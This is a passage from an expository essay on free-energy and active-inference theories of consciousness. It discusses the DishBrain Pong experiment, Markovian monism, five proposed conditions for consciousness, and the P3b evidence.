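Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, tested DishBrain, a system whose status is much less obvious. They grew about 800,000 mouse brain cells, or a million human ones, in a single layer on a chip covered with electrodes. They then connected the chip to a version of Pong, the arcade game in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball.

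1. Eight electrodes told the culture about the ball. The place of the stimulation showed the ball's height, and its rate, from 4 to 40 pulses a second, showed how close the ball was.
2. Activity in some regions of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down.
3. If the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same brief burst, at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second.
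4. If the paddle missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

Nobody rewarded the cultures in the usual sense. Kagan and his colleagues reasoned that if neurons act to minimise free energy, they should learn to avoid unpredictable input, which they could do by hitting the ball.

They compared the average number of hits before a miss in the first five minutes of a session with the average over the next fifteen. Across 399 sessions, the mouse and human cultures improved significantly. Chips that held only nutrient fluid didn't, nor did simulated paddles driven by random noise or cultures that received no information about the ball. The human cultures began significantly worse than the fluid and noise controls and ended better than both. In a second experiment of 486 sessions, cultures improved significantly only when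 a miss brought unpredictable stimulation, not when it brought a silent pause or when the ball bounced and the game went on.

The controls make it hard to dismiss the result as an accident of the wiring, but it has limits. In the first experiment, the 239 sessions with playing cultures came from only 20 cultures, so they weren't 239 independent trials. The cultures also seemed to start afresh each time, with no robust improvement from day to day.

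It is less clear that free energy explains the learning. The stimulation was more predictable after a hit than after a miss, but it was also faster and much shorter. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the bursts after hits may have stabilised the connections between neurons, since high firing rates are known to strengthen them. A fairer test would keep the rate and duration the same and vary only the predictability.

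They also measured the entropy of the cultures' activity as a stand-in for average surprise. As they had predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after unpredictable stimulation. But it rose even higher after the silent pauses, which produced less learning. They describe the findings as supportive but "not conclusive". In a comment published by the Science Media Centre (2022), one expert called the behaviour simple, though interesting, circuit responses.

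The published objection was mainly about the word "sentience". In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter by thirty researchers, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) defended other scientists' negative reaction to the paper and challenged its key claim, that a layer of neurons can "display intelligent and sentient behavior". Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentience" in a deflationary, technical sense. They accused their critics of equivocation and proposed that papers include glossaries.

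The weak, technical sense of "sentience" comes from Friston and colleagues, who define it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" and say they don't mean subjective experience. A system is sentient in this sense if it has sensory states that affect what happens inside it. In the strong sense, a sentient being has experiences, and many writers add that some of these experiences must feel good or bad. Seth also distinguishes mere responsiveness from experiences that feel good or bad.

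A glossary would reduce the confusion, but it wouldn't justify "sentience" in the title of the 2022 paper. By the weak definition, a Watt governor is sentient, and so is a culture that has never played Pong, so no experiment is needed to show it. Kagan and colleagues add that the response must come "through adaptive internal processes", but that makes the claim one about learning, and "learning" would have been a better word for it. The choice of "sentience" also led an essay for the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, to take up the strong sense and consider what would follow if the culture could feel pleasure and pain. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, a later study comparing such cultures with artificial learning systems, instead credits DishBrain with "simple biological intelligence".

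DishBrain also lacks the connection with survival on which the argument for consciousness depends. The staff fed the cultures however badly they played, and missing the ball did them no known harm. The experimenters decided which outcomes counted as desirable.

### Markovian monism

Friston and colleagues developed their definition of sentience as part of a view they call Markovian monism, which consists of two claims. First, there is fundamentally only one type of thing and one type of irreducible property, so minds aren't made of anything extra. Second, every system with a Markov blanket has properties that matter for understanding consciousness. That is, if such a system has mental properties, it has them partly because it has a Markov blanket.

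The view rests on two ways of describing the same internal states, each with its own measure of distance. The first description is physical. If many copies of the burrow animal's brain started with the same neural activity, random disturbances would spread them out until their activity covered the usual range for such a brain. At each moment there is a probability distribution over the brain's internal states, and one can measure how far it has moved. Friston and colleagues call this the intrinsic geometry because it concerns only the internal states.

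The second description treats an internal state as standing for a belief about the outside. Suppose one level of activity in a group of neurons stands for a temperature of 37 °C and a slightly higher level stands for 38 °C. How far apart these beliefs are depends on their precision. If each belief has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the change from one to the other covers a distance of 2. If the standard deviation is 2 °C, the two beliefs overlap heavily and the distance is only 0.5. Formally, a small step dμ in the average of a Gaussian belief has the length

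dℓ = dμ / σ

where σ is the standard deviation. This is the extrinsic geometry. The same change in the brain can therefore be a large step in one description and a small one in the other.

Friston and colleagues warn against identifying the physical description with matter and the description in terms of beliefs with mind. They write that the two geometries don't by themselves give a system mental states or consciousness. One can map a system's internal states to beliefs even if the system has no beliefs. In their example, one could say that a lectern believes the best way to persist is to do nothing. They then compare several ways to interpret the mathematics.

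| Reading | What the description in terms of beliefs refers to | A single cell |
|---|---|---|
| Panprotopsychism | Ingredients that aren't conscious alone but make up experience when enough of them combine in the right way | Has ingredients, but not necessarily experience |
| Neutral monism | One side of a reality that is neither mental nor physical at bottom | Has a mind |
| Dual-aspect monism | A mental aspect that can't be reduced to the physical one | Has a mind |
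| Reductive materialism | A pattern in physical states that is worth describing in complex systems | Behaves as if it had beliefs |

They prefer materialism but say they can't conclusively rule out the other readings. Those all require that every system with a blanket really represents probabilities, and two of them would imply that single cells have minds. Panprotopsychism also requires the ingredients of experience to be more than physical structure, but encoding a probability distribution seems to be structural. Dual-aspect monism requires two descriptions that can't be reduced to each other, but here each can be derived from the other. Solms, Friston's co-author in 2018, bases his answer to the hard problem on dual-aspect monism, so people who share the mathematics can evidently still disagree about the metaphysics.

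On the materialist reading, "conscious" is a vague word like "heap". Three grains of sand aren't a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a collection into one, yet a heap is nothing but grains. Likewise, adding a little structure to an unconscious system might never make it conscious, although enough of the right structure would. Friston and colleagues think this helps explain why people believe they can imagine an exact but unconscious copy of a person, when they may really be imagining a slightly different system.

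The comparison with a pile of sand answers the complaint that there has to be a sharp line between bacteria and people. But someone who knows everything about the structure of a bee's brain may still wonder whether the bee feels anything, whereas knowing where every grain lies settles whether the sand is piled up. The comparison also leaves open which kind of structure matters for consciousness. A system could have any amount of the wrong kind and never become conscious.

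The paper's comparison with integrated information theory runs into the generality problem again. Tononi's theory starts from five properties it takes to be essential to experience, including unity and definiteness. Friston and colleagues argue informally that systems with a Markov blanket have matching properties. An internal state encodes one overall belief, however many things the belief is about, which corresponds to unity. The belief is also one particular distribution, which corresponds to definiteness. But the arms of a governor also encode one definite estimate of the engine's speed. If even a governor has the matching properties, they can't help to identify conscious systems.

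The paper acknowledges that Markovian monism "is not a theory of consciousness". It offers the speculative hypothesis that further constraints on generative models might let us say which systems are conscious. The main constraint it suggests is that the model should reach far into the future and compare several possible courses of action. Even this is partly a matter of degree, because a thermostat's model also covers some time, though very little.

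### Too few constraints

In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (2021), Doerig, Schurger and Herzog similarly criticised predictive processing as too unconstrained to count as a theory of consciousness. They assessed thirteen theories by asking whether each could distinguish conscious from unconscious states in people, whether it implied that tiny networks are conscious, and what it implied about systems very unlike humans.

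The network that estimated the burrow animal's temperature needs only three units, one for the estimate and two for the errors. If predictive coding is enough for consciousness, this network is conscious. Anyone who thinks consciousness takes more units, more layers or a particular kind of connection has to explain which and why, and the idea of prediction doesn't determine the answer.

The variety of theories built on the framework supports the criticism. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* counts nine. One treats the special character of experience as a kind of illusion that arises from the brain's simplified model of its own attention. Another adds a variable that represents whether the system is aware of anything at all. A third combines prediction with the global workspace. The list also includes Solms's theory and Markovian monism. According to the review, these theories don't all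 try to explain the same thing, but they often disagree where they overlap. If the framework can accommodate them all, accepting it doesn't tell us which is true.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the principle doesn't apply to everything. A cloud of smoke has no lasting boundary, and Aguilera and colleagues found that few systems, even among the simplest, meet its mathematical conditions. That is true, but it doesn't help premise 5. The conditions concern statistical independence and have no obvious connection with experience, so a jar of gas might satisfy them while a brain doesn't. Even under a stricter principle, a modeller could write down a generative model for a governor directly, as Baltieri and his co-authors did. The reply also implies that persisting isn't enough to make something minimise free energy, which removes much of the support for premise 2.

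Seth and Hohwy gave Doerig and his co-authors a different answer in 2021. They proposed predictive processing as a theory for consciousness science rather than a theory of consciousness, and Seth took the same position in 2025 with Cleeremans and Mudrik. Newton's laws similarly apply to both bridges and rocks, and nobody faults them for not defining a bridge. This seems the most reasonable way to understand the framework, but it means giving up premise 5 as stated. A more specific theory then has to explain what separates a dog from a bacterium, and that theory may not need free energy. For instance, if consciousness required comparing possible futures, an ordinary planning program could do that without using free energy.

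Generality can also be an advantage when researchers compare theories. If they express two theories as generative models in the same mathematical language, they can fit both to the same recordings and see which does better after accounting for each model's complexity. Free energy can serve as the score because it approximates the surprise of the data under a model. If one model's free energy is 3 nats lower than the other's and both approximations are good, the data are about 20 times more probable under that model. Ryan Smith's group used this kind of comparison to choose between explanations of how people tapped to their heartbeats.

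This defence works only if the competing models make different predictions, so it too relies on the specific theories. It uses free energy to measure how well each model does, which doesn't favour any of them in advance. The comparison also needs data on when experience is present, and these come mostly from people who can say what they saw or felt. Researchers have no such reports from a bacterium or a dish of neurons. Before applying the winning model to either, they would have to argue which of its features determine whether experience is present in people, and why those features should matter in the same way in these other systems.

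## Further conditions proposed to separate conscious from unconscious systems

Since 2018, researchers who use active inference have made at least five proposals about what a system needs, besides low free energy, to be conscious. Friston is an author of four of them. In their 2020 paper on Markovian monism, Friston and colleagues hoped that the right constraints on generative models would also explain why the typical features of consciousness occur together, which merely listing them can't do. The five proposals concern how far ahead a system looks, whether it tracks its own control, how its parts connect, whether its model covers itself, and which of its beliefs can guide a choice.

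### Depth: modelling actions not yet taken

Unlike a reflex, a planner mostly predicts observations that never occur, because it carries out only one of the plans it considers. Friston proposed in 2018 that a mind comes into being when a system's model gains the depth to plan in this way, and that consciousness is inference about one's own future, particularly the consequences of one's possible actions. *Conscious active inference I* describes depth as the length of time and the number of possible trajectories that an agent can consider. For instance, an agent that chooses between two actions at each of five steps has 32 possible trajectories. The burrow animal has no such depth when it shivers, but has some when it compares staying put with moving to another burrow.

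Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy proposed a similar condition in 2020. A bacterium changes its behaviour when its surroundings change, but they reserve the word "cognition" for systems that can detach themselves from the present and work out what would happen if they acted differently. Their criterion is about cognition, so applying it to consciousness requires a further argument.

One such argument is that a planner's model has to include the planner as a cause of what happens next, which gives it something like a point of view. Another, from perception, is Seth's 2014 suggestion that a tomato looks solid because the perceiver's model includes counterfactual predictions, which describe how the tomato's appearance would change if the perceiver moved. For some people with synaesthesia, letters evoke colours that don't look like properties of real objects. Seth attributes this to the model containing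 few counterfactual predictions about these colours. This may well explain why the tomato seems real and the colour doesn't, but the synaesthete still experiences the colour, so a lack of these predictions changes an experience without removing it.

The main difficulty is that it seems possible to plan without experiencing anything, or to have an experience without planning. A chess program compares millions of possible continuations, while a sudden toothache hurts before the sufferer has considered doing anything about it. Friston could exclude the chess program because its plans don't concern its own continued existence, but then he would be excluding it for something other than the depth of its planning. He could also say that the person with toothache is conscious because she is able to plan, even if she isn't planning now. But she keeps that ability in some form during dreamless sleep.

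### A model of one's own control

Deane (2021), in *Consciousness in active inference*, agrees that choosing between plans isn't enough. He also requires "subjective valuation", which means that the system estimates how well its actions bring about the outcomes it expects. Mathematically, the system infers the precision of expected free energy, the same γ that rose after encouraging evidence and fell after discouraging evidence in Hesp and colleagues' model of valence. Deane adds that the estimate must cover several timescales at once. For example, someone tipping a watering can expects the water to reach the pot within a second and the plant to grow over the following weeks, and may be much surer of controlling the water than the growth.

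To estimate its control, a brain has to separate what it caused from what happened to it. It predicts the sensory consequences of its own movements and weakens the signals that match these predictions. This is why people can't tickle themselves and why a room doesn't seem to jump when they move their eyes. If someone wearing a virtual reality headset sees a virtual hand move differently from their real one, the predictions fail and the person feels less in control of the virtual hand. This estimate of control also guides what the agent does next. A pianist who makes slower progress than she expected with a difficult piece feels bad and may switch to an easier one, though she needn't doubt her ability to act in general.

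Deane connects this with experience through Nagel's remark that there is something it is like *for* a conscious organism. In Deane's account, a signal means something for the organism because it affects how far the organism can rely on its plans. He calls this valuation subjective because it can be wrong, as when an organism is overconfident or underconfident about its control. But a weather forecast can be overconfident too, so this sense of "subjective" differs from Nagel's, which concerns what it is like to be the organism.

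The proposal has clear implications for some animals. The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and it inhibits reflexes that its own movements would otherwise set off. Colin Klein and Andrew Barron found no evidence that this involves a model of what different actions would achieve. A hungry worm moves more and searches at random, whereas hungry ants, bees and rodents return to places where they have found food before. Deane therefore thinks the nematode is unlikely to be conscious. He finds better evidence in more elaborate uses of self-prediction, such as when a bat compares the call it sent out with the returning echo, or a young songbird adjusts its song towards its tutor's.

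These markers are not fully reliable, because the human cerebellum probably makes such predictions too, apparently without producing experience. A bird or bat could therefore have excellent self-prediction in circuits that contribute nothing to what it feels.

A more direct challenge comes from the psychedelic drug 5-MeO-DMT, which can produce what users describe as a complete loss of self. "There was no me," one wrote. The philosopher Raphaël Millière and others argue that such states are vividly conscious, so no form of self-consciousness can be necessary for consciousness. In reply, Deane explains the loss of self using a theory by Robin Carhart-Harris and Friston, in which psychedelics reduce the precision of high-level beliefs, so that prediction errors which lower levels would normally explain away travel up through the brain. The results of acting, and even of thinking, become unpredictable,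 so the system stops modelling itself as the cause of anything, and the person feels that the self has dissolved. But people in this state still report bliss or terror. Deane concludes that valuation continues after the rest of the self-model has gone, and is therefore the most basic part of experience.

This reply is ingenious, but part of his evidence counts against it. He cites one person who said that sensory input was "not translated into needs, feelings, or acting by 'me'". Deane reads this as a sign that the person's preferences had lost their influence. Taken literally, the remark describes perception without feeling, which his theory rules out. He also attributes depersonalisation, a condition in which the world seems flat and unreal, to a general loss of inferred control, so he has to explain why it is dull while the psychedelic state is ecstatic. He adds that psychedelics relax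 unmet preferences, which ends the suffering those preferences cause, and make sensory signals seem unusually informative. Both additions are plausible, but they let the theory fit almost any mood.

The reply also weakens the condition. Deane accepts that if bare valuation doesn't count as self-consciousness, then his theory isn't one of self-consciousness. Once the deep self-model is optional, the condition requires only a process that checks how well control is going. The second feedback loop in Ashby's homeostat did that, and nobody thinks the machine felt anything. Deane can require more levels and longer timescales, but he doesn't specify how many levels or how long a timescale would be enough.

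### An innermost screen

*The inner screen model of consciousness* (Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues, 2023) looks instead at how a brain divides into parts. The model combines Markov blankets with the holographic principle from physics, according to which everything an outside observer can learn about a region is encoded on its boundary.

1. Neurons, circuits and whole regions of the brain can each have a Markov blanket, so the brain contains blankets within blankets.
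2. Each blanket acts as a screen on which the parts on either side write and read. If one part writes the digits 1011 and then reads 1001, the mismatch is its prediction error.
3. Screens further in summarise the ones further out, and track slower and more general features of the world.
4. Behind one screen lies a group of states that doesn't divide into further parts with blankets of their own. This is the innermost screen.
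5. The active states of the innermost screen change how other parts of the brain influence one another. This hidden action selects what reaches the screen, and so what the person experiences.

The fifth step is stricter than it sounds. Suppose a signal y from one group of neurons drives the activity x of another, and a is the activity of the innermost screen. There are two simple ways for a to affect x:

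dx/dt = −x + y + a

dx/dt = −x + ay

In the first equation, a raises x by a fixed amount, and an extra unit of y adds one unit to the level at which x settles, whatever the value of a. In the second, an extra unit of y adds one unit when a is 1 and three when a is 3. Only the second kind of influence counts, because it changes the connection between x and y. The brainstem's arousal nuclei have this kind of influence, so Ramstead and his co-authors suggest that these nuclei are the active states of the innermost screen, and that the neurons which send signals to them but receive no direct signals back make up its interior. Solms and Seth could each agree with part of this proposal, since the brainstem controls what appears on the screen and the cortex supplies the concepts behind it.

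One reason to connect inner boundaries with experience is memory. Chris Fields and colleagues earlier hypothesized that a system can't keep even a short-term record for itself unless it has at least two separate parts that exchange information. But every organism, including a single cell, has such compartments, so Ramstead and colleagues need the further conditions. A second reason is attention. Ramstead and colleagues claim that people can experience only what they can attend to. They compare breathing, which people can usually feel, with the heartbeat, which they usually can't, and say the only difference in how the brain handles the two is that we can consciously attend to the effects of breathing.

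The heartbeat studies make that claim hard to accept, because many people felt little even while attending to their hearts, and felt more while holding their breath. The strength of the signal evidently matters as well as the ability to attend to it. People can also control their breathing directly, which they can't do with their hearts.

A brain may also not have one innermost screen. Its interior is indivisible only "at the scale in question", and at a finer scale it consists of neurons that each have a blanket. Whether a group of states is irreducible therefore depends partly on how finely someone chooses to describe it, but that choice presumably doesn't affect whether a person is in pain.

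Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that their model resembles the old idea of a homunculus, a little person in the head who watches what the senses deliver. An ordinary homunculus would need another inside it, and so on without end, but theirs doesn't because its interior isn't divided any further. Stopping the regress still doesn't explain why anything behind the last screen experiences what is on it. They also ask why the conscious thing should be the whole person and not the small system behind the screen. They distinguish the innermost blanket, the clearest candidate for what makes up consciousness, from the surrounding layers, which may only make it possible. That distinction leaves the question open, and it implies that the rest of the body supports consciousness without being part of it.

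### A loop through the whole system

Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025), in *A beautiful loop*, set three conditions.

1. **A world model.** The system simulates a world, and the simulation determines what it can know or act on. They call this an epistemic field.
2. **Competition.** Inferences compete to enter the world model, and those that fit together and reduce uncertainty in the long run succeed. They call this Bayesian binding.
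3. **Epistemic depth.** The system repeatedly shares its beliefs with all its parts, so that the world model comes to contain the knowledge that it exists.

The third condition depends on a "hyper-model", which predicts how much weight inferences at every layer should get. Suppose someone walks from a sunlit street into a dark cellar. The hyper-model reduces the weight of vision throughout the system and increases the weight of touch and memory. These new weights change what the person believes about the cellar, and the new beliefs then affect the weights. As a result, the system's model of the world includes knowledge of how it is currently knowing things.

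This is supposed to explain why experience involves awareness as well as contents. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish it from self-consciousness because the model registers the whole field of experience, not a particular self within it. The theory can therefore accommodate the loss of self under psychedelics more easily than Deane's. Someone absorbed in a film, or a meditator with almost no thoughts, could have a lot of epistemic depth without thinking about themselves.

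The hyper-model's variables encode how reliable different inferences are, and it is hard to see how that would give a system the knowledge that its model exists. A system could learn that vision is unreliable in the dark and pass this information to every layer without representing the fact that it has a model. *Awareness of being* suggests that a further kind of attention, directed at the settings that control a system's modes of thinking, might supply this knowledge, but describes the connection as speculative. Even if it did, we could still ask whether the system is aware of anything, just as we could of a machine built to store a description of itself and use it to adjust its own settings. If "knows" means conscious knowledge, the third condition assumes what it should explain, but if it means only that the information is present and in use, such a machine might meet the condition.

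### A minimal theory of conscious beliefs

The fifth proposal is the most cautious. Hohwy and Seth (2020) don't regard predictive processing as a theory of consciousness, but in *Predictive processing as a systematic basis for identifying the neural correlates* they allowed that parts of it might eventually become one. Whyte and colleagues then examined what existing active inference models of conscious experience had in common. They presented the result using a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who divided a research programme into a hard core, which its supporters keep, and a protective belt of assumptions, which they can revise when a prediction fails.

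The hard core has three parts.

1. Perception minimises variational free energy, and the choice of policies minimises expected free energy.
2. The contents of consciousness correspond to beliefs about hidden states of the world, the body or the brain. Experience can't change without a change in such beliefs, although beliefs can change without any change in experience.
3. A belief is conscious if it is slow enough and precise enough to be able to inform a choice between policies. This happens where the brain turns continuous estimates into discrete alternatives.

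The burrow animal can illustrate the third part. Its temperature readings fluctuate by a fraction of a degree many times a second. A reflex can follow every fluctuation, but a decision to leave the burrow needs something steadier, such as a belief that distinguishes "cold" from "warm enough". That belief also has to be fairly definite. If the animal gives "cold" a probability of 0.55, the belief hardly favours one policy over another, while a probability of 0.95 may be enough to decide. Whyte and colleagues add that there is no fixed threshold, because some decisions need more certainty than others. The belief also doesn't have to guide an actual decision, as long as it could.

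In their account, the relevant beliefs are at the intermediate levels of the model, because the continuous levels change too fast, and the deepest discrete levels too slowly, to match what we see and hear from moment to moment.

The same architecture suggests an explanation of sleep. In non-REM sleep, when people report fewer dreams, the brain has low levels of acetylcholine. In the model, this reduces the precision of the signals between levels, so the deeper level receives little information from the others and hardly updates its beliefs. In REM sleep, acetylcholine is high and the levels communicate, but noradrenaline is low, which makes the model's predictions of how one state leads to the next less certain. Suppose the model includes two possible scenes and assigns a probability of only 71% to the present one lasting another moment. Without evidence from outside, the probability it assigns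 to the same scene still being in place falls to 54% after three moments. This might be why a kitchen can turn into a railway station in a dream without surprising the dreamer.

The protective belt contains almost everything else, including the detailed structure of each model and how its variables map onto brain activity. For instance, one earlier model treated the decision to report a stimulus as a choice among policies tied to particular things the agent might see. Some newer evidence suggests that people may instead make a general judgement about whether anything is there. If that is right, this model would probably fail, but a successor could keep the hard core. Other parts of the belt would be much harder to give up. Nearly every active inference model of attention assumes that attending to a signal means giving it more precision, so an effect of attention that couldn't work this way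 would force revisions to almost all of them.

Whyte and colleagues acknowledge the worry that this leaves too much freedom. Following Lakatos, they think revisions are healthy if they lead to new predictions and a bad sign if they only explain away failures. They also limit the third part of the core to humans and animals with similar brains, in which they regard the condition as necessary and sufficient for a belief to be conscious. They take no position on very different systems. This restriction is sensible, since the evidence comes almost entirely from people, but it means that the theory can't support premise 5, that the framework explains which systems are conscious in general.

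The best objection to Whyte and colleagues' condition is that they found it by looking at which beliefs in the models drive reports of experience, so they may have discovered what makes information available for a report and not what makes it felt. Hohwy and Seth describe the problem themselves. Three brain states may reliably accompany seeing a face, even though the first only causes the experience and the third only results from it. A belief that is ready to guide reports could also be an effect of experience. Blindsight suggests that information can guide responses without being felt. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but when asked to guess between two alternatives there, they are right far more often than chance. Whyte and colleagues could answer that this information is too weak or too fleeting to guide policies unless an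 experimenter asks for a guess. They may be right, but to show it they need an independent measure of "slow enough" and "precise enough".

### The same cases under each proposal

The table applies each condition to five systems as if meeting it were enough for consciousness, although some researchers, such as Ramstead and colleagues, aim only to identify necessary conditions.

| System | Depth | Model of own control | Innermost screen | Loop | Minimal theory |
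|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | No verdict |
| Bacterium | No | No | Unclear | No | No verdict |
| Dreamless sleeper | No, if the model must be in use | No, if valuation has stopped | No, if hidden action has stopped | No, if the loop has stopped | No |
| Dreaming sleeper | Yes, if the dreamer considers actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planning robot | Yes | Only if it tracks its own control | Depends on its internal connections | Only if its model covers itself | No verdict |

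The proposals mostly agree about the first two systems, which are the easier cases. Whether the bacterium is conscious under the inner-screen model is unclear. It has the internal boundaries that Fields's hypothesis requires, but it may not have an innermost screen that adjusts the links between its other parts, though cells do contain molecules that make one chemical reaction more or less sensitive to another.

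The dreamless sleeper is a more useful test, because a theory is wrong if it implies that this sleeper is conscious. Every proposal can give the right answer if it requires the relevant process to be running and not merely possible. That requirement is awkward for depth, because someone gazing at a grey wall would have to compare possible actions the whole time to keep experiencing the wall. The minimal theory has less trouble, since it only requires that a belief be able to guide a choice, and in dreamless sleep the disconnection between levels removes that ability. Deane's condition has to distinguish valuation, which has stopped, from the regulation that still keeps the sleeper breathing and warm.

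The proposals differ most clearly on the planning robot. If depth alone is enough, the robot counts as conscious. But it may plan a route through a warehouse without estimating how reliable its planning is, and so fail Deane's test. If engineers added that estimate, the robot might pass the test while the connections between its circuits remained quite unlike those of an innermost screen.

The theories Friston has co-authored also disagree about where in the brain to look for consciousness. Ramstead and colleagues associate it with the deepest levels, where the innermost screen is. Whyte and colleagues think those levels are too slow to match perceptual experience. Laukkonen and colleagues write that the world model knows itself "non-locally", which doesn't seem to describe a screen in a particular place. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience* tries to reconcile the first two,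 arguing that experience can consist of beliefs, as Whyte and colleagues require, if a screen encodes a coarse summary. This removes a conflict about what experience consists of, but the theories still disagree about which level matters. The free energy principle alone gives no reason to choose one position over another.

### Derived from the principle or borrowed from other theories

None of the conditions follows from the free energy principle alone, though depth comes closest. Ramstead and colleagues repeat an argument that random disturbances average out in any large enough system, so it moves precisely and predictably. If the system's actions also affect its interior only indirectly, through what it senses, then it will look as if it were choosing actions by their expected free energy. The argument depends on this extra assumption, and it shows only that the system *looks* as if it plans.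 Being large and predictable does not amount to planning, since a planet is both and does not plan its orbit.

Deane takes the precision of policies from active inference, the idea that consciousness requires a self-model from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, and the importance of feeling from Damasio, Solms and others. The inner-screen model starts from Markov blankets and identifies the interior of the innermost one with something like the global workspace. Ramstead and colleagues also compare its beliefs about attention with higher-order theories, in which a mental state becomes conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. In the beautiful loop, the competition among inferences closely resembles competition for the global workspace, and the model's representation of itself resembles the self-representation in higher-order theories, except that it is distributed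 across the whole system.

Whyte and colleagues are the most open about this. They regard the first two parts of their core as in some sense entailed by the mathematics of active inference, but describe the third, which separates conscious beliefs from unconscious ones, as an inference to the best explanation of the models that have worked so far. They compare this third part with earlier philosophical theories in which a state is conscious because it is available for further use, whether or not anything uses it.

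The framework can reasonably borrow an idea if it improves it. Someone who writes a workspace as a generative model has to decide what enters it, how fast and with what precision, and these decisions may lead to predictions that the verbal theory didn't make. But if such a prediction succeeds, it supports the borrowed idea at least as much as the free energy principle, because a rival could describe the same workspace in different mathematics and make the same prediction.

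*Bayesian theories of consciousness* identifies two elements that recur across the theories in this family, the precision and the complexity of the generative model. These are useful for comparing the theories, but as they stand they can't separate conscious from unconscious systems, because the model of people tapping to tones has a precision and the cerebellum presumably has a complex model. The theories agree on these two properties partly because both are so general.

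### Does viability still do any work?

The argument for consciousness began with an organism that must stay within certain limits or die, but none of the five conditions requires such an organism. A system with no metabolism could look ahead, track its control and model itself, and an innermost screen depends on how parts connect, not on what maintains them.

Suppose two agents have identical models and make identical choices. If the first agent's temperature leaves the range from 36 to 40 °C, it dies. If the second agent's temperature leaves that range, a technician resets it. If a condition concerns only their models, either both agents meet it or neither does. A defender who accepts that the two agents are alike in consciousness gives viability no role in premise 5, since whether a system can die no longer helps to decide whether it is conscious. A defender who thinks only the first agent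 is conscious needs to explain how the prospect of dying affects what that agent feels now, while its temperature is normal.

Nave's account of living things suggests a better reply. If the first agent is an organism, it differs from the second even when it is safe, because it is continually rebuilding the structures that keep it going. The difference therefore needn't depend on a danger that may never arise. But this reply makes self-production a separate condition, which none of the five proposals contains. Seth's biological naturalism has such a condition, and Solms and Friston include minimal physical conditions for being alive among those they think suffice for feeling. Both positions still need an argument that rebuilding a cell contributes something to experience that planning or self-modelling can't.

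Deane gives viability the largest role of the five, since the system evaluates how well it brings about states that suit its kind of body. He can explain chronic pain, for example, as a strong expectation of being healthy that no action can fulfil, an explanation that still works when the pain is steady and fully predicted. But the mathematics works with any preferences. A designer could replace "stay healthy" with "keep the warehouse tidy" without changing any estimate of control. If the resulting system would no longer be conscious, the content of the preferences matters as well as the self-model, and Deane would have to say which contents are enough.

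Viability has a clearer role in explaining which feelings animals have, such as thirst or a fear of falling, and that role does not depend on which, if any, of the five conditions is correct.

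## Experiments that could tell for or against

Different brain processes count as conscious under the five conditions, so experiments should be able to tell the conditions apart. Most of the existing evidence comes from computer models, and its strength varies. A simulation that reproduces results its makers already knew shows only that the theory can accommodate them. A model fitted to data is more informative if it outperforms a competing model, or if the fitted values also predict something else. In the vibrating-capsule study, for example, the precision estimated from people's reports also tracked their brain responses. A successful prediction is even stronger evidence if it was made in advance and contradicts a rival theory.

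### Seeing with and without reporting

When people report seeing a briefly flashed image, electrodes on the scalp usually record a large wave called the P3b, which starts about 300 milliseconds after the image. Many researchers took this wave, together with activity at the front of the brain, as a sign of consciousness. In 2021 Christopher Whyte and Ryan Smith published an active inference model that produces a similar response. Its first level infers what the image shows, and its second level keeps track of the scene long enough to choose a report. When they increased the precision of the visual signal, which stood for both a stronger image and more attention, the model's reports and second-level activity rose steeply rather than in proportion. The simulation reproduced known data, since Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues had described this pattern in 2006.

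The model also predicted that a clear, attended image should produce a smaller P3b when people correctly expect it, because the image then changes their second-level beliefs less. If the image raises the probability they assign to a face to 0.99, the change is 0.09 for someone who started at 0.9 and 0.49 for someone who started at 0.5. Whyte and colleagues report that Schlossmacher and others independently confirmed this in 2020. That paper came out before the journal issue containing the model, so Schlossmacher and others probably didn't design their experiment to test it. Psychologists have also known since the 1970s that improbable events evoke larger waves of this kind, and few rival theories would have predicted otherwise.

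Experiments in which people see something but don't have to report it were harder for the model to explain. In them, the P3b disappeared, and the frontal activity shrank or vanished. In 2022 Whyte, Hohwy and Smith revised the model to account for this by treating the effort of holding something in working memory as an action.

1. The first level identifies the image whether or not a report is due.
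2. If a report is due, the agent strengthens the messages between the levels and holds on to its second-level belief. This produces high second-level activity and a P3b.
3. If no report is due, the agent doesn't make this effort, so there is less activity and no P3b.
4. The second-level belief is still definite enough that the agent would almost always have reported the image if the task had required it.

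They established the fourth step by running the report task at many signal strengths and recording how often a given second-level belief led to a report.

According to the revised model, an image that someone sees should produce a strong early response in visual areas, but a late frontal response only if the image matters for the task. An experiment that combined scalp recordings with brain scans found this pattern. Images that people saw but didn't need for the task evoked a large N170, an early response that faces typically produce, with weak frontal activity and no P3b. Images they needed evoked strong frontal activity and a large P3b. Whyte and colleagues count this as a successful prediction. But researchers had reported the missing P3b as early as 2014, and the modellers revised the model to account for it, so this is mostly an explanation after the fact.

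A second, riskier prediction was that signals travelling from visual to frontal cortex should carry precise information about what a person sees, even when they don't have to report anything. Whyte and colleagues credit Rowe and colleagues with confirming this in 2024, two years after the model. However, Rowe and colleagues found such information whether or not people were aware of the stimulus. So the model seems right about what reaches the front of the brain, but the arrival of this information can't be what makes an image conscious.

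The result also doesn't separate active inference from global workspace theory, because both predict that frontal areas receive the contents of consciousness. Whyte and Smith presented their active inference model as a version of workspace theory. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* later reported a general lack of the sudden, widespread activity that workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared. An active inference model with the same architecture may have to explain this too.

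### Sounds during sleep

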